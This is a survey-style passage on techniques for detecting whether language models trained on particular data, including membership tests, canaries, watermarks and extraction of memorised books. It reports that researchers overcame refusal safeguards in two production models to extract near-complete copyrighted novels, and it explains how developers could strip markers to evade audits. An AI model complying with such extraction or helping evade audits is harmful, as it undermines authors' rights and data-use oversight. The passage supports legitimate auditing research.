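| A model fine-tuned on the author's own text completes short passages | 0.500 | 0.522 |

For the last method, the investigator cuts the author's work into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them, and fine-tunes an open model on some of them. She then gives that model the opening of each remaining passage and has it generate an ending. The author's real endings form the suspect set, and the generated endings form the held-out set. Each pair of endings follows the same opening, so the two sets match in topic and position in the text.

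A small difference between real and generated text remains, so Zhao and colleagues add a calibration step. They train two classifiers to output 1 for generated endings and 0 for real ones. One of them, c_text, reads only the words. The other, c_comb, also receives the suspected model's membership scores. For each pair of endings, they compute

Δ = [c_comb(generated) − c_comb(real)] − [c_text(generated) − c_text(real)].

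Suppose c_text outputs 0.53 for a generated ending and 0.49 for the real one, while c_comb outputs 0.56 and 0.47. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.09, so Δ is 0.05. If Δ is positive on average, the model's scores help identify the real endings beyond what the text classifier found in the words, and the test attributes this to training.

A positive result could also come from the difference between human and machine writing, because a model's loss can help tell them apart even if the model trained on neither, as Koike and colleagues showed. Zhao and colleagues limit this risk by forcing all the weights on membership scores to be positive, so that a low loss can count only as a sign of a real ending. Machine-written text usually has the lower loss, so this difference alone does not produce a false positive.

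With this method, the p-value for the blogger was 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for the others. At a threshold of 0.05, the method correctly identified both the training text and the unused text for all 16 parts of the Pile that were tested. But for four of those parts, the p-value for unused text was between 0.06 and 0.09, so these would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

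In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) use a different remedy for the traces that an image generator leaves. They create altered versions of the suspect images to serve as non-members, and pass the suspect images themselves through the generator's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds each image, so that both sets carry similar artefacts. Their method estimates what share of a collection a developer used, with an average error of 0.058 for one large image model. They did not test collections from which the developer had used nothing, so the results do not show how often the method would wrongly indicate use.

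### Adding an example from the same dataset

Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC) avoids held-out text altogether by comparing a model with itself. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compute the average log-probability of each text x twice, once alone and once with another text from the same dataset in front of it. If Δ(x) is the second value minus the first, the dataset's score is

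S = (number of texts with Δ(x) < 0) / (number of texts).

If the extra text makes 85 of 100 benchmark questions harder to predict, the score is 85%. The reasoning is that an example from an unfamiliar dataset helps the model by showing it the format and vocabulary. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the extra text may disrupt what it has memorised. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, though some reach 60%.

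CoDeC separated datasets that a model had trained on from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for the plain loss. The unseen datasets all appeared after the training cutoff, so this was again a split by date. In a second, more convincing experiment, Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on datasets of known status, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% each time.

CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text. When the team fine-tuned a model on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the score was also high for MMLU questions that the model had not trained on. Similarly, the open model OLMo 7B's scores for its training datasets were close to their final values after 10,000 of 477,000 updates. The model had processed only about 2% of its data by then, and it could not have memorised texts it had not yet reached. Zawalski and colleagues therefore say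 that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. A high score on one newspaper's archive, for example, could result from training on other newspapers.

### The 2026 audit

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested all three methods on 25 models in June 2026. Of their 335 evaluations with a known right answer, 201 (60%) gave the correct result. Adding up their results by method gives these totals, with inconclusive CoDeC scores counted as wrong:

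| Method | Correct | Evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference with real held-out text | 105 | 144 | 73% |
| Dataset inference with synthetic held-out text | 25 | 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 | 144 | 49% |

The clearest false positives involve the post-trained versions of OLMo 2. The Allen Institute trained these models on the training questions of GSM8K, but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark. The auditors used each benchmark's test questions as the held-out set. Dataset inference flagged all three sets of training questions at all three model sizes, so six of its nine positive results were false.

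Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions differ in difficulty, style or construction. The method flagged every set of training questions, whether or not the model had trained on it, so its correct answers on GSM8K are little evidence that it works. Always answering "not trained" would have been correct in 15 of these 18 evaluations, compared with 12 for dataset inference and 9 for CoDeC.

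The synthetic method had too little text to work with. Benchmarks are small, so the auditors gave the generator only 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile. Its imitations were so poor that a text-only classifier could detect them with AUCs from 0.788 to 0.899, which left little for the membership scores to add. The test missed the training text in all 16 cases. For all four Pythia models, it also wrongly flagged posts from the discussion site Hacker News as training text when they had not been used in training.

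The auditors then repeated the test with text that Zhao and colleagues had released, produced by a generator trained on nearly all of each part. The text-only AUCs fell to about 0.55 and the false positives disappeared, but the test still missed the training text in 9 of 16 cases. Most benchmarks are too small for this method, though a newspaper archive may be large enough.

On the same four parts of the Pile, CoDeC flagged both the training and the test text for every Pythia model. It did better at ranking broad groups of datasets for OLMo 2. Pretraining sources scored highest, followed by post-training datasets and then benchmarks used only for evaluation. The groups' scores overlapped too much to judge any one benchmark.

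The audit also found false negatives. Dataset inference failed to detect the training questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, in all seven medical models tested. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not use a dataset.

Dataset inference flagged the GSM8K training questions for the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 models but not for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose training data are not fully public. The auditors infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on these questions. They tested all the models on the same two sets of questions, so a difference between the sets cannot by itself explain why Gemma 3's result differed. However, the same difference may affect the model families differently, or the test may have missed Gemma 3's exposure to the training questions.

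### The order of the questions

Benchmark creators can get a much better control from the order of their questions. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) use the fact that a benchmark file lists its questions in a fixed order that usually has no meaning. If the creators shuffled the questions before publishing them, the published order is a random draw from all possible orders. A model that never trained on the file would give that order a higher probability than others only by chance, but a model that did train on it may have learned which question follows which.

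The investigator computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions m times and computes it again for each shuffled copy. If k of the shuffled copies are more probable than the original, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

The p-value is 0.01 if none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the published order. If the model has not trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 versions, so it comes first 1% of the time.

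This test needs no outside control set because the shuffled copies contain exactly the same questions as the original, so date, topic, style, difficulty and fame all match. The objection about publication is also much weaker, because a model can't learn the order of the file from websites that discuss single questions. A website that reproduces the questions in order contains a copy of the file, so training on it is also exposure to the benchmark.

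The guarantee depends on the published order being as good as random, a property called exchangeability. Exchangeability fails if, for example, the questions are numbered or the file places duplicates together. To check for such problems, Oren and colleagues used BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, as a negative control. It showed no significant preference for the published order of seven common benchmarks. MMLU consists of 57 separate files, and the team excluded 14 that failed a similar check with BioMedLM and GPT-2, which is older than MMLU.

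Very small p-values would require a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also devised a faster test. They split the file into blocks, usually 50, and shuffle the questions only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published version. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across the blocks is above zero.

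The positive control was a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The faster version of the test missed the three sets that appeared once, giving p-values from 0.156 to 0.478. For the sets that appeared ten or more times, every p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰. Detection became fairly reliable when a set appeared about four times.

Oren and colleagues then tested four open models on eight public benchmarks and found little sign that the models had been trained on the benchmark files. The most suspicious result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions called ARC-Easy, which is borderline given how many tests they ran.

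The test detects only training on a file in its published order. If a developer shuffled the questions or trained on reworded versions, the test would probably not detect it. It also does not suit a newspaper archive, because articles in date order are not exchangeable. Later articles follow up earlier ones, so even a model that never trained on the archive would assign the real order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

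The test is impractical with text-only access because it requires the probability of text that the investigator supplies. The investigator could estimate that probability by sampling, but at ten samples per word, a file of 1,000 questions with 50 words each would take 500,000 requests for a single order of the questions. The test needs many orders, and the estimates would also be noisy. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) later applied the test, also only to open models.

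### Versions that need only text

Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models. CatShift, a method from *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses this access to test whether a model was trained on a suspect dataset. The researchers fine-tune the model on part of the dataset, then compare its completions of other passages from that dataset before and after. They repeat this with a dataset the model has never trained on. If the model had already trained on the suspect dataset, they expect its completions to change more for that dataset than for the other one, because fine-tuning revives what the model had partly forgotten.

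CatShift had an AUC of 0.979 for Pythia-410M on the Pile, with the Pile's validation portions as the control. For GPT-3.5, the p-value was 0.00006 for the older books in BookMIA and 0.711 for the newer ones. The two groups of books also differ in age and probably in fame, which could explain the GPT-3.5 result. CatShift works without token probabilities but still needs a well-matched control set.

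Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, use other models as the control instead of other text. Their datasets contain instructions and answers, the kind developers use in post-training. They show that a close match between a model's answer and the dataset's answer is weak evidence that the model was trained on the dataset. Before any fine-tuning on a dataset called Dolly, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave near-copies of 263 of the dataset's 1,506 answers to information retrieval questions, and after fine-tuning it gave near-copies of 290.

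They therefore take five open models that did not train on the dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They keep only the questions for which fine-tuning moved every model's answer much closer to the dataset's answer. For each one, they check whether the suspected model answers more like the fine-tuned copies or the originals. If it answers more like the fine-tuned copies on more than half of the questions, they conclude that its developer used the dataset.

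For each of four datasets, the method correctly classified 20 models trained on the dataset and 20 that were not. In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on one half of a dataset and tested whether the method would flag them as trained on the other half. The method made no errors on two of the datasets, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 25 models on the third and 3 of 25 on the fourth. A developer whose data only resembled the suspect dataset would therefore face some risk of a false accusation.

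These experiments mostly concern fine-tuning, and Zhou and colleagues usually trained their own models for three passes over a dataset. A newspaper could turn its archive into questions and answers and apply the same method. However, a single pass during pretraining would probably change a closed model's answers far less, so the test could easily miss it.

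## Planting random markers before publication

Instead of searching for a control set later, a publisher can create one by drawing a string at random from a known set and putting it in an article before the article goes online. The other strings in the set serve as the control, because only chance determined which one was published. The question-order test of Oren and colleagues also gets its guarantee from a shuffle before publication.

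Researchers use the word "canary" both for these random markers and for strings with nearly the opposite purpose. A *random canary* lets its author test later whether a developer trained on the document, provided the developer didn't remove the marker. A *filter canary* is a fixed, unique string that benchmark creators put in their files so that developers who know the string can find the files and leave them out of the training data.

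### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues recommend a test based on ranks, arguing that nobody can otherwise measure the false positive rate for a closed model. A newspaper starts with a set X of possible strings, such as all nine-digit numbers, and draws one at random, x, to publish with an article. Once the model is released, an investigator computes its loss on every string in X and sorts the strings from lowest loss to highest. She accuses the developer of training on the article if x is among the first k.

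Suppose the developer did not train on x. The draw then had no influence on the model, so the strings would come out in the same order whichever one the newspaper had published. At most k strings can be among the first k, and x is equally likely to be any of the |X| strings. Therefore

FPR = Pr[rank(x) ≤ k] ≤ k / |X|.

With 1,000 possible strings and k = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. A billion nine-digit numbers are too many to score, so the investigator can draw 999 unused ones at random and rank x among them by loss. If x has the lowest loss of the 1,000, the p-value is 1/1,000.

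The bound holds for every model that the developer could have trained without x, so it also holds on average over all of them. The investigator doesn't need to retrain anything or know what else was in the training data. The bound also covers the "bad model" described earlier, whose loss on one particular text is low by luck. Some string in X may have an oddly low loss, but this causes a false accusation only if the newspaper happened to draw that string.

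The proof requires the newspaper to draw x truly at random. An editor who types whatever feels random will favour patterns that people like, and a model trained on human text may predict those patterns better than the unused strings. The newspaper should also fix X and deposit a record of the draw with a third party before publication. Otherwise the investigator could later choose comparison strings to which the model assigns low probability.

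The proof also requires that x, unlike a published article, has no effect on other text. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a part of the web page that crawlers collect but browsers do not display. A site that copies the whole page may still copy the string, and a developer who trained on that copy would fail the test without ever having visited the newspaper's site. A positive result therefore shows that the marked page reached the training data, but not how it got there.

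### Asking the model to choose

An investigator with text-only access can't compute losses, but she can ask the model to choose. Suppose the newspaper published 20 documents with one canary in each, and drew each canary from its own list of four strings. For every document, the investigator shows the model the four strings in random order and asks which one belongs to it. A model that has never trained on the documents may prefer some strings to others, but the draw took no account of its preferences, so its choice is right one time in four. The number of correct answers, C, follows a binomial distribution:

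Pr[C ≥ c] = Σ (20 choose j) · (1/4)^j · (3/4)^(20−j), summed over j = c … 20.

Guessing gives 5 correct answers on average.

| Correct answers out of 20 | Chance of at least that many by guessing |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.102 |
| 9 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.014 |
| 12 | 0.001 |

The random order matters because if the true string always came first, a model that always picked option A would get all 20 right.

The same random process generates all four strings, so the baseline is exactly 25% and doesn't have to be estimated from newer documents, as it does in the DE-COP quiz.

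A score of 10 or more is good evidence that at least some of the documents were in the training data. But a model is likely to reach 10 only if it has memorized many of the strings. A model that has memorized eight and guesses the rest scores 10 or more about 84% of the time, compared with only 19% for one that has memorized four.

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to protect benchmarks. It adds questions that contain an odd trigger phrase, such as advice to trust one's intuition, and labels them with a randomly drawn answer instead of the correct one. A model that trains on the file learns to give that answer whenever the phrase appears. If a model has not trained on the file, the number of triggers for which its most frequent answer matches the drawn one follows a binomial distribution with B trials and a success rate of 1/K, where B is the number of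 triggers and K is the number of answer options.

One trigger isn't enough, because a clean model can match its answer by luck. On a benchmark with ten options, two of five clean models did. With eight triggers, no clean model matched more than one, while all five models that Cheng and colleagues had fine-tuned on the file matched at least seven. The chance of a clean model matching that many is less than one in a million. However, these models were fine-tuned for one pass on little besides the benchmark, which leaves a far stronger trace than a few pages in a pretraining collection would.

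### How many copies a marker needs

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch anyone who copied them. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They placed traps, mostly machine-written sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, in 7,500 public-domain books. Each book had its own trap, repeated up to 1,000 times at random places, and the model trained on the books twice. The non-members were sequences that came from the same generator but were not added to any book.

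The table shows AUCs for the best of three scores, which divides the loss by the loss under a reference model, Llama 2 7B.

| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

On books without traps, two existing tests had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524, so the longest and most frequent traps revealed something those tests missed. The other traps had little effect. To test whether this was because they were unrelated to the surrounding text, Meeus and colleagues also repeated 50-token excerpts from the books themselves, but at 100 copies the AUC was 0.492. However, among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable sequences to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

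An AUC of 0.748 is too low to support an accusation based on one book. But a publisher can generate as many unused traps as it wants, so it can compare several trapped books with a control group of any size. If the scores are roughly normal, about seven books with 1,000 copies of a trap in each would give a test with a 5% false-alarm rate an 80% chance of detecting that a model was trained on them. With 100 copies in each, it would take about 25 books.

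Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, spread one random string over many documents instead of repeating it within one. They then compute

z = (loss on the published string − average loss on unused strings) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the losses on the unused strings. A z below −2 counts as detection, which keeps the false positive rate under 5% if the losses are roughly normal. Longer strings work better because their average loss varies less by chance.

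Wei and colleagues lacked the resources to train a very large model, so they looked for random-looking strings in the training data of an existing one. They chose BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its training data included Stack Exchange posts, which contain many hashes, codes of fixed length that software computes from files. Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times in the training data were reliably detectable. One 128-character hash reached a z of about −10 with only 12 occurrences, whereas 32-character hashes gave strong results only above 100 occurrences. Two long hashes were hard to detect despite many occurrences, because all the copies were in the same document and so appeared in few training batches.

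The posted hashes weren't chosen at random, so this result is a guide to how many copies a marker needs, not a test of a marker. BLOOM needed far fewer copies than CroissantLLM, probably because it has over a hundred times as many parameters and trained on about an eighth as much text. The figure of 90 copies comes from a training set of about 366 billion tokens. If the number needed rises in proportion to the training data, as the Hubble experiments suggest, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3,700 copies. A newspaper that publishes 100 articles a day could reach that number in under six weeks by putting one copy in each article. A larger model might need fewer, since Wei and colleagues found in small-scale tests that watermarks weakened as the training data grew but stayed strong when the model grew as well.

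How well a model memorises a canary is a poor measure of how well it memorises ordinary text. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, reports that inserting more canaries can greatly increase memorisation, which makes it hard to generalise from canaries to real data. Other publishers' canaries could therefore make a newspaper's marker easier or harder to detect, but they can't raise the false positive rate of the rank test, because they don't depend on which string the newspaper drew.

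### Markers made of ordinary prose

Random characters are easy to spot, and a model may recognise them without ever producing them in conversation. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented fact instead. The team made up a traditional pie and drew its country of origin, meat, vegetable and fruit from lists of 50 candidates each. A language model then wrote 1,000 different documents about the pie. The team added these to 100 million tokens of ordinary text, trained the open model OLMo-7B on the mixture, and then fine-tuned it on trivia questions.

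76.5% of this model's answers about the pie were correct. A model that had not been trained on the pie would still have a most common answer to each question, but the chance that all four would match the randomly drawn answers is 1 in 6.25 million. The test works with text-only access, and fine-tuning weakened the marker only slightly, with z going from −5.4 to −4.6.

This training data had one document mentioning the pie for every 100,000 tokens. At that density, a collection of 15 trillion tokens would need 150 million such documents. An invented fact is also more likely than a meaningless string to influence other text. Cui and colleagues would hide the fact from human visitors, but a search engine or an AI assistant that reads the page could repeat it to someone who then writes about it.

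Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, turn the whole document into the marker. A language model rewrites each document several times. For each version, a secret random key marks some words as "green" at every step, and the program makes those words slightly more probable. The publisher releases one version and keeps the others private. For each document, the investigator computes

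d = (perplexity of the public version) − (average perplexity of the private versions),

where perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. She then runs a t-test to check whether d is below zero on average.

A machine wrote both sides of the comparison, which avoids the usual problem with machine-written controls. On four of five benchmarks, a classifier using word counts separated the original questions from their rewrites with an AUC above 0.8, but it could not separate rewrites with different keys. Rastogi and colleagues then trained Pythia 1B further on 6.7 billion tokens that included four rewritten benchmarks, once each. The p-values were between 0.0007 and 0.000007 for the included questions, and between 0.15 and 0.56 for questions from the same benchmarks held out of training.

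STAMP succeeded after a single exposure, while the traps needed hundreds, because it pools evidence from a whole benchmark and every sentence carries part of the signal. The training run was also far smaller than a closed model's. Like the traps and the random strings, STAMP needs token probabilities.

Its false positive rate can exceed the stated level, even though the keys are random. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) showed this by applying the method to clean models with many different keys. A likely reason is that one public key serves a whole dataset. If a model happens to favor that key's green words, every document's score shifts in the same direction, but the t-test treats the documents as independent. The publisher could avoid this by drawing the public version separately for each document.

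Publication creates a further problem, because other sites quote only the public version. Rastogi and colleagues argue that publishing a text affects the public and private versions equally because they all mean the same, but this is true only of the content, not the wording. The risk is small for benchmark questions that nobody quotes. A newspaper would also have to let a machine rewrite its articles. When researchers judged rewrites of 40 of their own abstracts, they accepted or preferred 28 and wanted changes to the other 12.

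Huang and colleagues designed a marker that changes less of the text and needs no token probabilities. They draw 250 pairs of fairly common words at random, then have a language model edit the documents so that the two words of each pair appear together more often. To test a model, they ask it 20,000 times to write a question. They count a pair as a hit if the correlation between its words is at least 0.03 higher in these outputs than in the original dataset.

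If the model did not train on the dataset, the drawn pairs should contain about the same share of hits as all the other possible pairs. If 2% of all pairs are hits, a random draw of 250 would contain 5 hits on average, and the probability of 12 or more would be about 0.005. As with the rank test, this calculation is valid for any model because the pairs were drawn at random.

The method detected the marker in 58 of 60 fine-tuning runs at the 5% level. An earlier text-only method, TRACE, detected it in 36. When other text diluted the marked questions to 0.7% of the fine-tuning data, results remained significant for the two larger models but not for the two smaller ones. Huang and colleagues have not tested the method in pretraining, where marked questions would be a far smaller share of the data.

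*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.892 and detection rates of 33% to 78% for five kinds of canary, but these figures come from a simulation, and no model was trained on the canaries. The simulation draws log-probabilities at random and uses a formula to raise their average for "trained" models. The formula includes a bonus for larger models and another for more canaries, so the finding that both improve detection is built into the simulation.

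### Why a null result says little

A marker has to survive many steps before a test can find it. The crawler must collect it, which is plausible even for hidden text. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible page element, and Common Crawl's crawler, Apache Nutch, retrieved it. The developer's software for extracting a page's main text may still remove the marker.

Deduplication is a more serious threat, because it targets the repetition that makes markers detectable. Meeus and colleagues point out that most developers remove duplicate documents rather than duplicate passages, so two articles that share only a trap would both be kept. Some developers do remove repeated passages. When Cui and colleagues applied a filter of this kind to 25 identical traps of 100 tokens, it deleted about half of them. It missed ten-character random strings because they were too short, and the documents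 about the pie because they shared too little wording. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a compromise: planting many slightly different versions of one trap instead of exact copies.

A developer who wants to remove markers can do better than standard filters. Cui and colleagues looked for sequences that appear unusually often for how improbable they are. Both the random strings and the repeated traps stood out from normal text, but the documents about the pie did not. A developer who removed the random strings this way could train on every article in an archive and still pass a test for them.

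A marker may reach the training data and still leave no detectable trace, as happened with most of the traps in CroissantLLM. When testers can see only the model's text output, they may also miss a marker because the model refuses to answer or fails to connect a string with its article. If the model gets 6 out of 20 on a newspaper's quiz, the newspaper has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the developer used its articles. To interpret such a score, the newspaper would need a positive control, such as similar canaries in pages that the developer is known to have used.

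### The BIG-bench string

The best-known filter canary comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks released in 2022. Its files contain a unique hexadecimal string, and its creators asked people to include the string when discussing the benchmark. According to the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the string has turned up in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The last two models date from November 2025, and their developers may have changed their filters since.

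No model could produce such a string by luck, so if it wrote the string without searching the web, its training data almost certainly contained it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an earlier post by the same author, reports that Gemini 3 Pro outputs the string reliably and infers that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data.

That inference is much weaker, because the BIG-bench string fails the rank test's requirement that a marker have no effect on other text. Creators of other benchmarks copied it into their own canaries so that a filter for BIG-bench would catch their files too, and bloggers added it to posts about AI evaluation. A model could have learned the string from any of these pages, many of which contain no test questions. The result does show that the developer did not remove every document containing the string.

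Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company does not filter by canary strings and uses other methods to remove benchmark data. In a reply under *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini describes a filter that looks for the benchmark questions themselves, whether or not the string is present. The commenter considers this stronger than filtering by canary, but would do both.

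According to the post, Google's approach is weaker because it misses any benchmark that nobody at Google thought to list. A search for the string would catch such a benchmark if its creators had included the string, but it would miss copies posted without it, which a search for known questions can catch. The string's presence or absence therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on a particular set of questions. The evidence is harder to explain for Anthropic because, according to the post, the company's public statements often strongly imply that it filters by canary.

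*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents discriminate, describes the limits of its own 28-character canary token. If a model outputs the token, benchmark text was in its training data or in the prompt, but this does not show that the model memorised the answers. If the token is missing, the model may still have trained on paraphrased questions that never carried it.

To estimate false positives, *AgentFairBench* searched 528 pieces of machine-written text for the token and found no match. This shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.6%. If the creators drew all 28 hexadecimal characters at random, the guarantee is much stronger, because the chance of an exact match at any given position in text written without knowledge of the token is 16⁻²⁸. A separate random token for each file, absent from every other page, would also link a match to that file. The BIG-bench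 string cannot do this because it has been widely copied.

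## Recovering long passages from production models

A model that writes out the BIG-bench string must have learned it somewhere, and a long enough passage of ordinary prose can provide the same kind of evidence. *Extraction* means getting a model to output text that it memorised in training. It works with text-only access and can succeed on text that nobody marked before publication.

### When a long match is evidence

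The probability that a model writes a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For n tokens with an average loss of L,

Pr(passage) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ = exp(−n · L).

A test based on loss relies on a small drop in L, which differences in date, style or fame can also cause. To write 50 tokens exactly, a model needs an L close to zero. Even if a text were so predictable that each token had a probability of one half, the model would write all 50 only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A model that has memorised the passage and gives each token a probability of 0.99 succeeds 61% of the time.

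Researchers treat the chance that a model will reproduce a long passage it has never seen as negligible. They base this on the text itself, because nobody has measured how often it happens with a closed model. The assumption fails if the passage is short or easy to predict. For example, any capable model can continue a list of numbers for pages. Researchers usually require a passage of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

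*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens below that minimum. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of passages from 5,000 Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 entries from after its cutoff. The model wrote the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the older entries and 1.8% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the 10-token matches can be explained without memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and one entry in 5,000, and that one entry contained older text. The 1.8% may be a little low because this is another split by date.

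The prompt must also not contain the answer. When the same team gave the assistant version of OLMo 2 32B a passage and told it to repeat the words, it succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages outside it. A prompt can also leak the answer less obviously. One published method counts a text as memorised if a computer search finds a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model produce it. Under a slightly relaxed version of this rule, Llama 2 13B counted as having memorised both Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. The prompt that produced Brunson's remark contained several of its words.

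### Books from four production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models on sale in August and September 2025. They used thirteen books from the Books3 collection, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. They chose mostly books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised well, so the results describe favourable cases. The team gave each model a few words from the start of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. They first had to overcome safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly.

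A model reproducing thousands of words will drop or change some. Counting only exact matches would miss much of what it has memorised, even in short passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that an older Llama model completes exactly 14% of the time. Also counting two slightly different versions raises this to 36%.

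Ahmed and colleagues wanted to allow small slips without counting chance overlaps, so they built up long blocks in stages:

1. Find runs of words that appear in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs separated by at most two words, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join what remains across gaps of at most ten words, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.

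The gaps must have nearly the same length in both texts, and only the matching words count. The score is the number of counted words divided by the length of the book. Suppose a model reproduces 45 words, changes one, reproduces 30 more, replaces the next six and then reproduces another 40. The first pass joins the 45 and the 30 into a run of 75 words, the second joins that run to the 40, and all 115 count. If the last run had been only 20 words, the total would have been 95 and none would count.

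The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because the team used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1's 4%, which is still about 3,200 words, mainly reflects where its refusals began, as it refused to continue after the first chapter.

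GPT-4.1's output for *A Game of Thrones* shows why the counting rule matters. The model produced scenes with the right characters and events but different wording, and it scored zero. A reader who knew the novel only vaguely might have mistaken the scenes for the original.

As a negative control, Ahmed and colleagues tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. Every model failed at the first step, as it should have. But this is weak evidence, because every model also failed at the first step with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel from Books3. The control also never reached the long continuation, so it did not test how often the block count picks up coincidences. The findings therefore depend on the length of the blocks, which is enough evidence in the case of a 6,000-word block generated from an initial prompt of a sentence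 or two.

### A later book by the same author

A better control would go through every step of the measurement. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public and whose training data included Books3. They paired each of four books from Books3 with a book its author published after the model's cutoff. The books in each pair share a genre, and in the Dan Brown and Suzanne Collins pairs, both belong to the same series.

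The team slid a window along each book. At each position, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly. They took the highest probability in the later book, rounded it up to a power of ten, and used that as the threshold for the earlier one. Coverage is the share of the earlier book's characters that lie in at least one 50-token passage above the threshold.

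| Author | Book in the training data | Coverage | Later book | Coverage | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown | *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | *The Secret of Secrets* | 0% | 10⁻²¹ |
| Suzanne Collins | *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 0% | 10⁻²⁷ |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates | *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | *The Message* | 0% | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Joseph Finder | *Killer Instinct* | Almost none | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 0% | 10⁻²⁴ |

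The later book's zeros follow from the design, because that book sets the threshold and nothing in it can score higher. For the same reason, the false positive rate is unknown, and a second control book by the same author might have set a different threshold. Most of the covered text scored far above the threshold, however. With thresholds 100,000 times higher, coverage was still 55.6% for Brown, 46.4% for Collins and 28.4% for Coates.

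Passages far above the threshold are hard to explain without memory of the wording, but those just above it are weak evidence, because the model may be more familiar with the earlier books in a general way. They are older and, in Brown's and Collins's cases, very famous, so the web is full of discussion of their plots and characters. The spillover that Banaei and colleagues measured on arXiv papers, about 0.044 nats per token, would make a 50-token passage nine times as probable. Fame could have a larger effect than spillover from a short training stage, but it would need to add 0.23 nats per token to make the passage 100,000 times as probable.

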